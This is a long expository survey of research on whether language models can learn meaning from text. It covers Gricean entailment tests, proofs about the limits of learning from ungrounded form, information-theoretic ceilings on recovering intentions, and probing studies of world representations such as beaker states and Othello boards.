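Real people do not write like this. After "I have two cats", hardly anyone adds "I have a cat", although it is true. "One is orange" is a much more natural continuation because it adds something. Paul Grice, who also proposed the definition of speaker meaning in terms of intentions, held that people in conversation try to be truthful and to say as much as is useful but no more. Merrill and colleagues turned this into a formula for how likely an author is to continue with y when she believes w and has already written x:

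p(y | x, w) ∝ exp(α·I(y | x; w) − c(y))

I is the information that y gives a reader who has already read x. It is zero if the reader could have inferred y from x, and negative if y would mislead the reader. c(y) is the effort of producing y, and α is how much the author cares about informing people relative to saving effort.

Comparing p(xy) with p(xx) no longer works, because x and y may take different amounts of effort. The revised test uses the end marker, written $. If x entails y, then after x neither y nor $ gives the reader any information, so the author's preference between them depends only on effort. The ratio p(xy)/p(x$) then measures the effort of y compared with stopping. There is another place to measure the same thing, because y can give no information after y itself. So if x entails y,

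p(xy)/p(x$) = p(yy)/p(y$)

Suppose that after "I have a cat", authors stop a hundred times as often as they repeat the sentence. If, after "I have two cats", they also stop a hundred times as often as they add "I have a cat", both ratios are 0.01 and the equation holds. "One is orange" would fail the test, because authors might well add it to "I have two cats" more often than they stop, but they would almost never write it twice.

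The 2022 paper presented this equation as another exact match for entailment, but a later erratum corrected this. The equation holds whenever x entails y, but it can also hold when y nearly contradicts x, presumably because the many situations in which y would mislead can cancel out the few in which it would be very informative. A learner using this equation could therefore mistake some near-contradictions for entailments.

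### How much text the test needs

Both theorems are about the true probabilities, which a learner can only estimate. One way to estimate them is to count how often each text occurs in a large collection. Merrill and colleagues calculated that about 10^10 sentences, roughly the amount of text used to train GPT-3, would guarantee good estimates for sentences of up to four words. For sentences of up to ten words, the number is about 10^17, ten million times as many.

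The amount of text required grows by a factor of about 21 with each extra word, because they assume that a writer of English effectively has about twenty choices for each word. Even ten trillion tokens would make only 5 × 10^11 sentences of twenty tokens each. The calculated amount is certainly enough, and a learner might need less, but counting looks hopeless for sentences of ordinary length.

A language model can do better than counting because it assigns probabilities to sentences it has never seen. But the test requires p(yy), the probability that somebody writes the same sentence twice in a row. People almost never do this, so a model can be badly wrong about p(yy) with hardly any effect on its training error. For this reason, Merrill and his co-authors doubted in 2022 that ordinary training would produce models that pass the test.

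The method did work in a very small artificial language. The language had three possible situations and seven utterances, one for each combination of situations in which an utterance could be true. A simulated author that followed the formula produced up to ten million texts. One learner counted whole texts, while another, a trigram model, predicted each utterance from the two before it. On average, entailed pairs came much closer than other pairs to satisfying the equation. With the same texts, the trigram model separated entailed pairs from other pairs better than the counting model did, so the learner's inductive bias mattered here too.

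### The test on real models

Two years later, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the test on actual language models and human sentences. They took logarithms of the equation to get a score:

E(x, y) = log p(xy) − log p(x$) − log p(yy) + log p(y$)

A score of zero means that the equation holds. Sentences that add information should score higher, since they are worth writing.

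The researchers used four large collections of sentence pairs that people had labelled for entailment: RTE, MNLI, WaNLI and ANLI. They range from about 2,500 to about 393,000 pairs. The researchers added five small sets built from templates, each for one kind of inference. They took the probabilities from the smallest and largest versions of GPT-2, OPT, Llama-1, Vicuna, Llama-2 and Llama-2-Chat. Vicuna and Llama-2-Chat had received further training as chatbots, but the others were base models.

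On the large collections, the scores predicted entailment better than chance and better than sentence length alone. But entailed pairs tended to score higher than the rest, the opposite of what was expected. Models that were better at predicting web text also did better on this reversed test. In a model called Pythia, which the researchers could examine at many stages of its training, results on three of the four collections rose sharply at the same point, after about one billion tokens, which is about as much language as a child would hear in a century.

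Some of this reversal occurs simply because the pairs without entailment include contradictions, and people are unlikely to follow a sentence with its opposite. Merrill and colleagues therefore repeated the 2024 analysis without contradictions and found much the same pattern, although the link with model quality was weaker in some cases. They also used a statistical procedure to choose the weight of each of the four terms, and the signs were mostly reversed there too.

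A more serious worry is that an entailed sentence usually repeats the words and topic of the one before it. A model might assign it a high probability for that reason alone, much as word vectors place "coffee" near "tea". The template sets help to rule this out. One of them pairs "Olivia saw Mia" with either "Mia was seen" or "Olivia was seen". Both reuse words from the first sentence, but only "Mia was seen" follows from it. The reversed test did better than chance on this set, which is fairly good evidence that the models' probabilities depend on who did what to whom, though only in very simple sentences.

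The original direction worked better for "and" and "or", and mostly for numbers too. "I saw James" entails "I saw James or Olivia", but people who know they saw James have little reason to add the vaguer claim. Grice's account seems right in these cases.

### Why people write what already follows

Grice's idealised authors almost never write a sentence that their earlier sentences entail. To find out whether real authors do, the 2024 team searched books, Wikipedia, news reports, Yelp reviews and answers on Yahoo for sentences that followed from the previous five. They kept only the sentences that two programs both classified as entailed, then removed the mistakes by hand.

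The rate ranged from 0.24 per cent of sentences on Wikipedia to 1.88 per cent in one of the news collections. The researchers estimate that writers who followed the formula would produce such a sentence at most about five times in 100,000, roughly a fiftieth of the Wikipedia rate.

About 44 per cent of these sentences were repetitions. One Yelp reviewer complained of finding a lemon in a beer, then added that it was not an orange but a lemon. Another 36 per cent were summaries or conclusions, as when a review lists everything wrong with a plate of oysters and ends by saying they were disappointing.

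These rates are still low, so entailed sentences are rare as a group, but each one can be more likely than each new sentence. This is because a passage entails only a few sentences that anyone would bother to write, while it is compatible with an enormous number of new ones.

Merrill and colleagues considered two reasons why people write redundantly. One is that writers might repeat themselves in case readers miss something. To allow for this, the researchers repeated the first sentence of each pair several times before computing the score, but the test still worked only in reverse. The repetition improved the results slightly, but adding blank spaces did too, so the improvement probably came from the extra computation that longer inputs allow.

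The preferred explanation is that writers give details before a conclusion because the details make it easier to take in. In models with about 70 billion weights, an irrelevant sentence between premise and conclusion lowered the score, as this explanation implies, but results for smaller models were inconsistent. The cause may instead be the models' errors in estimating probabilities rather than people's habits.

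### Later tests of models' probabilities

Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) used a stricter standard in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*. They asked whether a model's probabilities for single words obey simple rules of logic. For example, if "dog" is an acceptable way to complete "A golden retriever is a", then "mammal" should be too. They counted a word as acceptable if its probability was high enough, given how many plausible alternatives there were. They tested base models from the Gemma-3, Llama-3 and Qwen3 families.

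Larger models often did worse. In 80 per cent of examples, the smallest Gemma-3 model satisfied the rule about dogs and mammals better than an uninformed guess would, while the largest one tested did so in 45 per cent. As the models grew, they gave less probability to the general word and more to the specific one. Richardson and colleagues caution that this does not make the larger models worse reasoners. A helpful person would also write "dog", because it tells the reader more, so the larger models may just be better at predicting human writing.

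The results for negation are harder to explain in this way. A word that correctly completes "A golden retriever is a" should not also complete "A golden retriever is not a", and vice versa. Across all the models, only 16 to 23 per cent of examples met this standard. In the rest, the probabilities made either both completions acceptable or neither. As with BERT and the robin, this may be partly because such sentences are rare in text, but a learner that depends on text cannot avoid that gap.

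Liu, Oh and Demberg (2026), in *Unpredictable But Expected*, tested nine language models for the preference for informative content that Grice described. If a passage begins by calling Mary a surprising person, people tend to find it easier to read that she dug a hole with a fork than with a shovel. In the models, this opening made "fork" more likely, but "shovel" was still the more likely word.

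Liu and colleagues point out that there are endless odd things to dig a hole with, so an expectation of something unusual is spread thinly across many possible continuations. When the models completed such sentences themselves, their completions did become more varied and less typical. The human results come from readers, so they do not show how writers choose their sentences. But they suggest that a writer's interest in being informative may be hard to detect in the probability of any one continuation, which is what the entailment test has to use.

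### True sentences near other true sentences

Writers' beliefs may also cause falsehoods to cluster in text. Someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to write that the Earth is flat. If falsehoods do cluster, a model can better predict the rest of a text by tracking whether it has been accurate so far. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) showed how this could teach a model to separate true statements from false ones without anyone labelling them.

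Each artificial text contained two facts, such as a country with its capital and a politician with his nationality. Either both facts were correct or both were filled in at random. A model that has memorised the correct answers can check the first fact to estimate how likely the second is to match the answer it memorised. If half the texts are correct and there are very many possible answers, this check reduces the model's error by one bit per text, the largest reduction it can provide.

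In the main experiment, 99 per cent of the texts were correct. A one-layer transformer memorised the facts within about 1,000 training steps. After about 7,500 steps, its internal states began to differ systematically between true and false statements, and at about the same time its predictions of the second fact in the false texts became less confident. Llama-3-8B, a model trained on ordinary text, behaved similarly. It was about four and a half times as likely to give the right answer after two true opening sentences as after two false ones.

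The evidence that falsehoods cluster in ordinary text is weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues found that events labelled as certainly false occurred together in news articles about twice as often as expected by chance. But an event gets that label if, according to the article, it did not happen, and an accurate article can report many such events. In their experiments, "true" also means only what the training text usually states, so a model trained on a widely shared mistake would learn to treat it as true.

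### What the authors contribute

All these results depend on texts having authors who believe things. Suppose the cat owners chose among all four options at random, regardless of their beliefs. Every pair of sentences would then have probability 1/16, so p(xy) would always equal p(xx). By the test, having no cats would entail having at least two.

Or suppose that, apart from the end marker, authors wrote only what they believed to be false. The text "at least one, at least two" could then come only from people with no cats, and its probability would be 1/27. The text "at least one, at least one" would also have probability 1/27, so, according to the test, having at least one cat would entail having at least two. The test would reverse every entailment between sentences. No amount of text would reveal the mistake, because liars writing in English produce the same texts as honest people writing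 in a language where each sentence means the opposite.

Merrill and colleagues also proved a more general theorem in 2022, which does not require authors to follow Grice. Roughly, text probabilities determine entailment as long as any two systems of meaning that differ on entailment would lead people to write differently. The proof gives no method for working out the entailments, and there may be none that a computer could carry out. The theorem also assumes a fixed account of how authors get from beliefs to sentences. It needs this assumption because, as the example of the liars shows, changing that account can change which sentences entail which without changing the text.

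So cognition enters through the people who wrote the data, even if the learner has none. The three readings of "without cognition" (*blank start*, *mindless training* and *mindless result*) are all about the learner, and these theorems conflict with none of them. The trigram model had no concepts and only counted, yet its counts reflected entailment because the simulated author had beliefs and preferred to be informative. In ordinary text, people supply those beliefs and purposes. Cheng and Cotterell similarly argue that communicative intentions shape the overall distribution of text, because each piece began with someone trying to get something across. But they also prove a limit on how well anyone can recover a particular intention from the words alone.

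The test came out reversed because the theory made a wrong assumption about how people write. It left out their habit of stating conclusions. The researchers discovered which way to read the scores by comparing them with human judgements of entailment, which a text-only learner does not have. A language model can use the pattern to predict text without those judgements, but the pattern is evidence of entailment only to someone who knows something about why people write what they do.

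## What has been proved about the limits of learning from text

The theorem that text can reveal entailment depends on strong assumptions about how people write. Other proofs show what text cannot teach, even to a learner with unlimited text and computing power. One concerns whether a learner can work out which expressions have the same value, a question closest to the view of meaning as inferential role. Another concerns communicative intention.

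### The assertion oracle

Before his work on entailment, William Merrill and three colleagues turned the dispute about programmers' tests into mathematics, in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021). In place of a collection of tests, they imagined an assertion oracle, a device that correctly answers any question about whether two expressions are equal:

ℵ(e, e′ | κ) = 1 if e and e′ have the same value in the context κ, and 0 if they do not

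The context κ is the text before and after the expression. In a language of sums, a learner could query the oracle on whether "2+6" and "5+3" are equal when "+4" follows them, and the oracle would return yes. A learner can't query a collection of code this way, but programmers mostly assert equalities that are true, so string frequencies in a large enough collection might provide much of the same information. The oracle is deliberately more helpful than real code, because a learner that fails with the oracle would also fail with only the assertions in real code.

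The learner's task is to emulate the language. One program turns each expression into a representation, such as a number, and may query the oracle any number of times as long as it eventually stops. A second program takes two representations and a context and must decide, without consulting the oracle, whether the two expressions have the same value in that context. It must be right for every pair of expressions in every context where both can appear. The same two programs must also work for a whole class of languages, because the learner isn't told in advance which one it will be given.

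A learner can succeed at emulation without knowing what expressions refer to. For example, it would know that "2+6" and "5+3" are equal without having to know that both stand for the number eight.

### Languages in which context makes no difference

A language is strongly transparent if every expression has the same value wherever it appears. The language of sums is strongly transparent, because "2+6" always equals 8. Python is not, because "x" can be 3 in one program and 7 in another. English isn't either, because "I" refers to whoever is speaking.

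*Provable Limitations* shows that a learner can emulate every strongly transparent language with a simple method. The learner lists all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and checks whether each one equals the expression it is trying to represent. It stops at the first match and represents the expression by that string's position in the list. The first match for both "2+6" and "5+3" is "8", so both expressions get the same number. The search always ends, because the list eventually reaches the expression itself. The second program only has to check whether two numbers match.

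This would be infeasible in practice, because ten digits and a plus sign can form more than 28 billion strings of up to ten characters. The proof shows only that the oracle's answers contain enough information. A variant of the method works for other relations, including entailment, but its representations grow exponentially with the length of the expression.

In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022) tested whether ordinary training could extract this kind of information. They built an artificial language out of "true", "false", "and", "or" and "not". They then trained a model with GPT-2's design on about 819 million correct equations between sentences in this language, such as "(true and false) = (false or false)". Next, they trained a probe, a small model that reads information off another model's internal states, to judge whether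 two unfamiliar sentences had the same value. The probe was right 98.8 per cent of the time, while a probe on an untrained model did no better than chance.

The model succeeded only because the text also included trivial equations, in which a sentence equals itself. Without them, the probe's accuracy fell to about 50 per cent, presumably because the model had not learned what the equals sign meant. A model designed to fill in blanks also scored about 50 per cent on the same test, even with the trivial equations. But when Wu and colleagues tested that model without a probe, by having it fill a blank with "true" or "false" to make an equation correct, it was right about 95 per cent of the time, so it had learned to work out the sentences' values even though the simple probe did not detect this.

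Wu and colleagues then changed the language so that "not true" or "not false" in one part of a sentence could reverse the meaning of "true" or "false" in another part. For the model with GPT-2's design, the probe's accuracy dropped to about 80 per cent. The context-dependent language was harder for this model, but the drop does not show that emulating the language is impossible. If there is only one language to learn and a computer can calculate its values, some learner can always emulate it, because a designer can build the language's rules into the learner.

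Wu and colleagues also studied a case of context dependence in English. "He speaks Lao" and "He speaks the official language of Laos" are true in the same circumstances. But someone who doesn't know that her neighbour Yuri Gagarin was the first person in space might want to meet Yuri Gagarin without wanting to meet the first person in space. When each sentence combined a verb like "speaks" with one like "wants", probes on GPT-2 and BERT could not detect whether substituting one phrase for another preserved the meaning. Both models are far weaker than current ones, so their failure is weak evidence about what can be learned from text.

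### The hidden number

In general, though, a learner cannot emulate languages in which values depend on context. To prove this, *Provable Limitations* uses a family of very simple languages. Every program in them defines a function, leq(), that checks whether a whole number n is less than M. Half the programs print leq(), and the other half print True. Each program specifies n but not M. The value of M is fixed within each language but differs between languages, and it can be any whole number or infinity. Anyone who knows M for a language can work out the result of every program in it.

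To emulate these languages, a learner must enable the second program to tell, for any n, whether leq() equals True. Suppose someone claims to have a learner that can do this for the whole family. An adversary can defeat it in four steps:

1. Give the learner the language in which M is infinite. Every whole number is less than infinity, so whenever the learner asks whether leq() equals True, the oracle says yes.
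2. Wait for the learner to finish. It has asked only finitely many questions, so there is a largest n among them, say 900.
3. Start again with the language in which M is 901. Every number up to 900 is less than 901, so the learner gets the same answers as before. It therefore asks the same questions and produces the same representations.
4. Ask the second program whether leq() equals True when n is 1,000. The right answer is yes if M is infinite and no if M is 901. But the program has received identical representations in the two cases, so it gives the same answer both times and is wrong once.

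Asking more questions does not help the learner, because the adversary can choose a larger number. The learner also cannot ask whether M is infinite. These languages contain only the two kinds of program, so no other expression can take M's place in a question.

### Infinite cases and exact answers

The proof works only if programs can contain numbers of any size. In a footnote, *Provable Limitations* points out that the learner can use binary search if n has a maximum. Suppose no program contains a number longer than six digits. The learner asks about 500,000 first, and each answer halves the range in which the cut-off can lie. Twenty questions are enough to settle every program, and each extra digit adds only three or four more. This bounded case is more realistic, since collections of text are finite and a language model can process only a limited amount at once.

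This family of languages must also allow M to be infinite. If a learner knew that M was finite, it could try 0, 1, 2 and so on until the answer changed to no, and would then know M exactly. The paper mentions another family without this weakness, in which M is a finite list of numbers and the programs check whether n is on the list. However many numbers the learner tries, it can't be sure it has found every number on the list.

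In both families, the learner's difficulty is that it cannot know when to stop. It could assume that M is infinite until an answer shows otherwise, and then find the exact value. This strategy would succeed for every value of M under the standard in Gold's theorem, which lets a learner settle on the right answer without knowing that it has done so.

Emulation also allows no mistakes, a restriction that Merrill and his co-authors acknowledge. They suggest studying a looser, probabilistic standard, which could make a large difference. Cheng and Cotterell cite evidence that how often people mention a number is roughly inversely proportional to its square. If that is right, fewer than one in a billion mentions of numbers involves a number above a billion. A learner that checked every case up to a billion and then assumed M was infinite would almost never make a mistake that anyone noticed.

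A human in the learner's position would also fail, however well she understood Python. Eyes and hands would not help her if she could still test only one value of n at a time. Someone would have to show her M. The theorem is therefore about finite evidence for claims that cover infinitely many cases, and is not specific to text. Text can also supply M, because real programs usually contain a line such as "M = 901", which the languages in the proof omit by design.

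The paper does not claim to prove anything about English, but it gives reasons to expect English to be harder to emulate than code. One is that the meaning of words such as "that" depends on the situation as well as on the surrounding text. Another is that collections of text mix authors who believe different things. Suppose the oracle counts two sentences as equivalent whenever at least one author thinks they are both true or both false. If Ann and Bob think both sentences are false, the answer is yes. If Ann thinks both are false and Bob thinks only the second is true, the answer is still yes, because of Ann. Even infinitely many answers could not reveal whether anyone believes the second sentence. Unlike this oracle, however, real text also shows how often people make an assertion, which would usually differ between the two cases.

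### "Every" and "plus"

An argument about the word "every" also depends on infinity. Asher, Bhar and colleagues (2023) claim to prove in *Limits for Learning with Language Models* that language models cannot learn its meaning for domains of unlimited size. They consider lists such as "object 1 is blue, object 2 is blue". They count a model as having learned "every" only if it keeps the probability of lists that fit "every object is blue" above some fixed threshold, however long the lists are.

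No ordinary language model can do this. If a model gives "is blue" a probability of 99.9 per cent each time, a run of 1,000 blue objects has a probability of about 37 per cent, and a run of 10,000 has a probability below 0.01 per cent. These low probabilities do not show that the model misunderstands "every", because a person may also doubt that 10,000 objects will all be blue while knowing that a single red one would make the sentence false. A second version of the proof assumes a learner that starts with no expectation that patterns continue, but such a learner could not generalise about anything.

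The most recent argument of this kind, in Barman, Naim and Asher's *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026), starts from a puzzle by the philosopher Saul Kripke that is related to Goodman's puzzle about "grue". In the puzzle, someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 works out that 68 plus 57 is 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", which gives the same results as addition when both numbers are below 57, and otherwise gives 5. Her past calculations are consistent with both meanings. Barman and colleagues conclude that a finite history of use, which is all a language model learns from, does not determine one rule for new cases.

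They also report that models which were nearly perfect at adding numbers of the lengths in their training data did very badly on longer ones. They examined six remedies from earlier research, and many helped, but none eliminated the problem. This is good evidence that those models had not learned a fully general procedure. The sceptical argument proves less, because people's experience of addition is finite too. Barman and colleagues note Kripke's answer that a community keeps correcting its speakers, whereas a model in a test faces a fixed set of judgements. However, a chatbot's users correct it quite often. Barman and colleagues also propose that a learner needs abstraction and recursion to get from examples to rules, but this leaves open whether training on text could produce those capacities.

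### How much a sentence leaves uncertain

Cheng and Cotterell used information theory to prove their limit in August 2026. They describe communication with three variables. M is the meaning the speaker intends, U is the utterance, and C is the context, which includes everything else the speaker and listener share. Unlike the context in the hidden-number proof, C includes the physical situation as well as the earlier conversation.

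The quantity that matters is H(M | U), the uncertainty about the meaning that remains once someone has read the utterance. It is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities. It has two parts:

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

H(M | U, C) is the uncertainty that remains for a listener who knows the context. Cheng and Cotterell assume this is usually small, because people generally understand each other. I(M; C | U) is the uncertainty that the context removes. A reader who has only the utterance is left with both.

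Suppose Wittgenstein's builder shouts only "Slab!" or "Beam!", and each shout can mean either "bring me one" or "look out, one is falling". If all four meanings are equally likely, the listener starts with two bits of uncertainty. Hearing "Slab!" leaves one bit, and looking at the crane removes it. So for meaning M, utterance U and context C, H(M | U) is one bit, H(M | U, C) is zero, and I(M; C | U) is one bit.

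A language model turns an utterance into internal states, from which another program can try to recover the meaning. The model calculates those states from the utterance, so they cannot contain any information about the meaning that the utterance lacked. A standard result called Fano's inequality then converts the remaining uncertainty into a ceiling on accuracy. If p is the probability of recovering the right meaning and |M| is the number of possible meanings,

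p ≤ 1 − [H(M | U) − H₂(p)] / log₂(|M| − 1)

H₂(p) is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right. It is one bit when p is 0.5 and zero when p is 0 or 1. Because p appears on both sides of the formula, one has to search for the largest value that satisfies it. The ceiling applies to any model, regardless of its size or how much text it was trained on.

For the builder's shouts, the formula gives a ceiling of about 0.81, but the best possible accuracy is 0.5, because somebody who hears "Slab!" and cannot see the crane has to guess between two equally likely meanings. The ceiling is correct but loose because the formula depends only on the amount of uncertainty, which is one bit here. One bit would also remain if one meaning had a probability of 81 per cent and the other three shared the rest equally, and a guesser could then be right 81 per cent of the time.

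### Pronouns and colours

Cheng and Cotterell compared the ceiling with the performance of actual systems, and no system exceeded it. If a ceiling is valid and calculated correctly, no system can exceed it, so how close the systems came is more informative.

The study began with six artificial languages, each with ten meanings, ten contexts and fifteen utterances. Ten of the utterances had fixed meanings, and the other five gave no information about the meaning without the context. The languages differed in how often speakers used each kind. When speakers use the fixed utterances 60 per cent of the time, a reader who doesn't know the context can get all of those right and a tenth of the others by guessing, for an overall accuracy of 64 per cent. The formula's upper bound for that language is about 81 per cent, so the bound is loose here too.

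The tests on real language used three text models (Qwen-2.5, Llama-3 and Gemma 2) and three that had also learned from images (Qwen-2.5 VL, LLaVA 1.5 and Gemma 3). The models had between 2 billion and 14 billion weights. For each model, a small network learned to predict the intended meaning from the model's internal states, using examples labelled with the right answer.

One task used 904,996 subtitles from Chinese television. Mandarin speakers can leave out a pronoun when the context makes it obvious, as English speakers do when they offer food and say "Want some?" They did so here about a fifth of the time. The systems had to name the intended pronoun, whether or not it appeared in the subtitle. A simple rule, which copied the pronoun if there was one and otherwise guessed "I", was right 85 per cent of the time. The language models did not do considerably better, and the image-trained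 models, which saw no pictures in this task, had no great advantage. The paper gives the ceiling as 0.93 in a figure and 0.94 in the text.

That ceiling may not be the right one for these models. Cheng and Cotterell appear to have calculated it by sorting the subtitles into thirteen forms, one for each of twelve pronouns and one for a missing pronoun. But the models read the whole subtitle, and its other words can indicate who is meant. For example, a question about whether somebody has chewing gum is more likely to be about "you" than about "I". The ceiling for models that read whole subtitles could therefore be higher, and a score of 0.95 would not contradict the theorem.

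In the colour task, a speaker and a listener saw the same three coloured squares. The speaker described one of them, for example as "darkish red", and the listener clicked on a square. Cheng and Cotterell kept the 38,975 rounds in which the listener chose correctly. The systems had to estimate the described colour's position in a three-dimensional space from the words alone, with each dimension scaled from 0 to 1. At a tolerance of 0.2, the ceiling was 0.70, and every model scored below it.

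This ceiling is also uncertain. There are too many possible descriptions to count, so Cheng and Cotterell estimated the remaining uncertainty from the errors of a trained classifier. If the classifier misses information in the words, the estimated uncertainty is too high and the ceiling too low. But they calculated its errors partly on its own training data, which may bias the estimate in the opposite direction.

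The proof for continuous meanings, such as colours, also has a gap. It places reference points at least twice the tolerance apart and assigns every meaning to the nearest one. It then assumes that a guess within the tolerance always has the same nearest point as the true meaning. On a line from 0 to 1 with a tolerance of 0.25, the reference points can be 0, 0.5 and 1. If the true meaning is 0.24 and the guess is 0.26, the guess is well within the tolerance, but 0.24 is nearest to 0 and 0.26 is nearest to 0.5.

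This can make the ceiling wrong. Suppose the meaning is either 0.24 or 0.26, with equal probability, and the utterance does not indicate which. Someone who always guesses 0.25 will be within the tolerance every time, yet the formula gives a ceiling of about 0.77. The artificial languages with continuous meanings were unlikely to reveal the problem, because every meaning lay within 0.1 of a reference point. The version for a finite number of meanings does not have this problem.

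A speaker who says "darkish red" also probably does not intend anyone to recover an exact shade. She wants her partner to click on the right square, and in all these rounds the partner did. If she intended only to pick out one of three squares, then a system that cannot see them lacks both the set of options and the correct choice.

### Interpreting an utterance and learning a language

The ceiling for a finite number of meanings applies to people as much as to machines. A Mandarin speaker who read one subtitle on a slip of paper would face the same uncertainty as a language model, and no amount of intelligence would remove it. The theorem shows that an utterance often contains too little information to determine what the speaker meant, not that machines lack an ability that people have.

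Language models seldom receive utterances in this form. They train on long passages, and much of what Cheng and Cotterell count as context is in the text before the utterance. A novel might describe a crane's chain snapping before the builder shouts "Slab!" If U is the whole passage rather than the shout alone, H(M | U) is close to zero and the ceiling is close to 1. The theorem still holds, but it rules out little. How much uncertainty remains after a whole chapter or conversation depends on how fully people describe their situations in writing, which these experiments did not measure.

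Cheng and Cotterell connect their result to learning with the principle that "what one cannot represent, one cannot learn". But a model can represent the possible meanings of "Slab!", and how likely each one is, without being able to tell which one a particular builder meant. People who know a language are often in the same position. Someone could know everything about how builders use the word and still be unable to tell what one of them meant by an isolated shout.

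They also suggest that in both their result and the hidden-number theorem, what is missing is grounding outside language, but the resemblance seems weaker. In the hidden-number languages, values depend only on the surrounding text and on M, and one more line of code could reveal M. In the builder's case, the missing information is about the crane, and a sentence describing it could supply that information.

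Cheng and Cotterell acknowledge several limitations. They could not test models with more than 14 billion weights, which might come closer to the ceiling. They did not study how far added context would raise that ceiling. Their account covers a single message from a speaker to a listener who share the same context, so it leaves out the questions and corrections people use when they misunderstand each other. They tested whether a meaning can be read off a model's internal states, but not whether the model uses it. No one seems to have published a reply to their paper yet.

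A model trained on thousands of stories about building sites could learn that "Slab!" is sometimes a request and sometimes a warning. Given the word alone, as in a text message, it would still identify the intended meaning only half the time, and so would an experienced builder.

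## What trained models represent of the world that text describes

The proofs about the limits of text don't settle how much actual language models learn from it. Researchers investigate this by checking whether the numbers inside a model, as it processes a text, track what the text describes, such as which chest holds a key or how far north a city lies. If they do, it is harder to defend *mindless result*, the claim that no process in the finished system counts as remembering, inferring or representing. The sense of meaning involved here is close to reference because it concerns the situations that would make a text true, although tracking a key may not be enough to refer to one.

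### Probes and interventions

Each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token in a text. In the largest Llama-2 model, each list has 8,192 entries. To find out what information the activations contain, researchers train a small model, called a probe, to extract it. For example, to test whether a model represents a kettle as empty, they could run thousands of short stories about kettles through it, record the activations at the word "kettle", and label each story "full" or "empty". They would then train the probe to predict the labels from the activations and test it on new stories. The simplest kind, a linear probe, only multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results.

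A probe can succeed even if the model does not represent the situation a story describes. If the activations only preserved the words of each story, a powerful probe could still learn from the labels that pouring out the water empties a kettle. Researchers guard against this by using weak probes and by training the same kind of probe on an untrained network, whose activations depend on the words but contain nothing learned from text.

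A model can also contain information that it does not use, just as the wear on a car's tyres carries information about the roads it has travelled but is not used to steer it. To test whether a model uses the information, researchers leave the story unchanged, alter the activations until the probe's output switches from "full" to "empty", and check whether the model now continues as if the kettle were empty.

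Millière and Buckner point out that philosophers usually expect that a representation can be wrong, and they suggest how to test for this. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. If the probe decodes "plural" from the activations, and changing them to "singular" corrects the verb, this is some evidence that the model misrepresented the subject. The test also needs a theory of what the activations are supposed to indicate, because otherwise there is no standard by which they could be wrong.

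### Keys, chests and beakers

In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) looked for this kind of tracking in BART and T5, two early text-only models. They trained both further on instructions that people wrote for draining, pouring and mixing coloured liquids in beakers, and on computer-generated text adventures in which a player explores a room and moves objects around. If a chest contains only a key and the player picks up the key, the chest becomes empty, although no sentence states this.

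The researchers trained linear probes to read the final state of each object from the activations at the words that mention it. The table gives the percentage of objects, or pairs of objects, for which every fact was right:

| Method | Beakers | Text adventures |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 75.5 | 96.9 |
| Probe on BART | 75.0 | 95.2 |
| Probe on an untrained network | 64.9 | 74.5 |
| Assuming that nothing changed | 62.7 | 74.1 |
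| Guessing the most common outcome | 32.4 | 81.8 |

The trained models did better than every baseline, but on the beaker texts they beat an untrained network by only about ten percentage points. The probe on T5 got an entire situation right in 14 per cent of the beaker texts and 54 per cent of the adventures. Most of the models' advantage came from their original training on books and web pages. Networks trained only on the beaker texts scored at most 62.8 per cent, and those trained only on the adventures scored at most 81.2 per cent.

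The intervention is more convincing. The researchers took two texts that opened with the same description of beakers. One ended with the first beaker being emptied, and the other with the second. In the activations from the first text, they replaced the part for the second beaker with the corresponding part from the other text. Neither text described both beakers as empty, but the combined activations should have represented them that way. T5 then wrote an instruction that made sense with both beakers empty 75.4 per cent of the time, compared with 37.9 and 29.1 per cent for the original activations. For BART, the figure was 57.7 per cent, compared with 20.4 and 16.1.

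Li, Nye and Andreas acknowledge that these situations contain only a few objects and are much simpler than Bender and Koller's coconut catapult. They also did not test whether errors in the models' internal states caused the errors in their writing, so they left Millière and Buckner's question about error open.

### A board that the model never saw

Board games allow a cleaner test because researchers can calculate the exact position after every move. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the current colours of discs all over the board, which may have changed many times during the game.

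For *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as "A4", and the model received no information about the rules, colours or board layout. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another copy without any games that started with one of the four possible opening moves. It chose illegal moves 0.02 per cent of the time when tested on games that included the kind they had removed.

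Linear probes at first identified the state of the board poorly. The best one got about 20 per cent of squares wrong on the trained model, compared with about 27 per cent for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. But a slightly more powerful probe got only 1.7 per cent wrong on the trained model, compared with about 25 per cent on the untrained one.

The researchers then edited the model's activations to change the colour of one disc, and compared the model's most likely moves with the legal moves on the altered board. They counted a mistake for each legal move it left out and each illegal move it included. The model averaged 0.12 mistakes per position, compared with 2.68 for its predictions from before the change. The method also worked on boards that no legal game could produce, where the model averaged 0.06 mistakes, compared with 2.59.

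The linear probes had failed because of how the researchers labelled the discs. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. A linear probe then classified up to 99.6 per cent of squares correctly. The new labels suit the task because, in these terms, the rule for legal moves is the same for both players. Nanda and colleagues could also change a disc's owner by adding a single vector to the activations at each layer, after which the model made only 0.10 mistakes per position. A probe this simple is unlikely to be computing the board from a list of moves.

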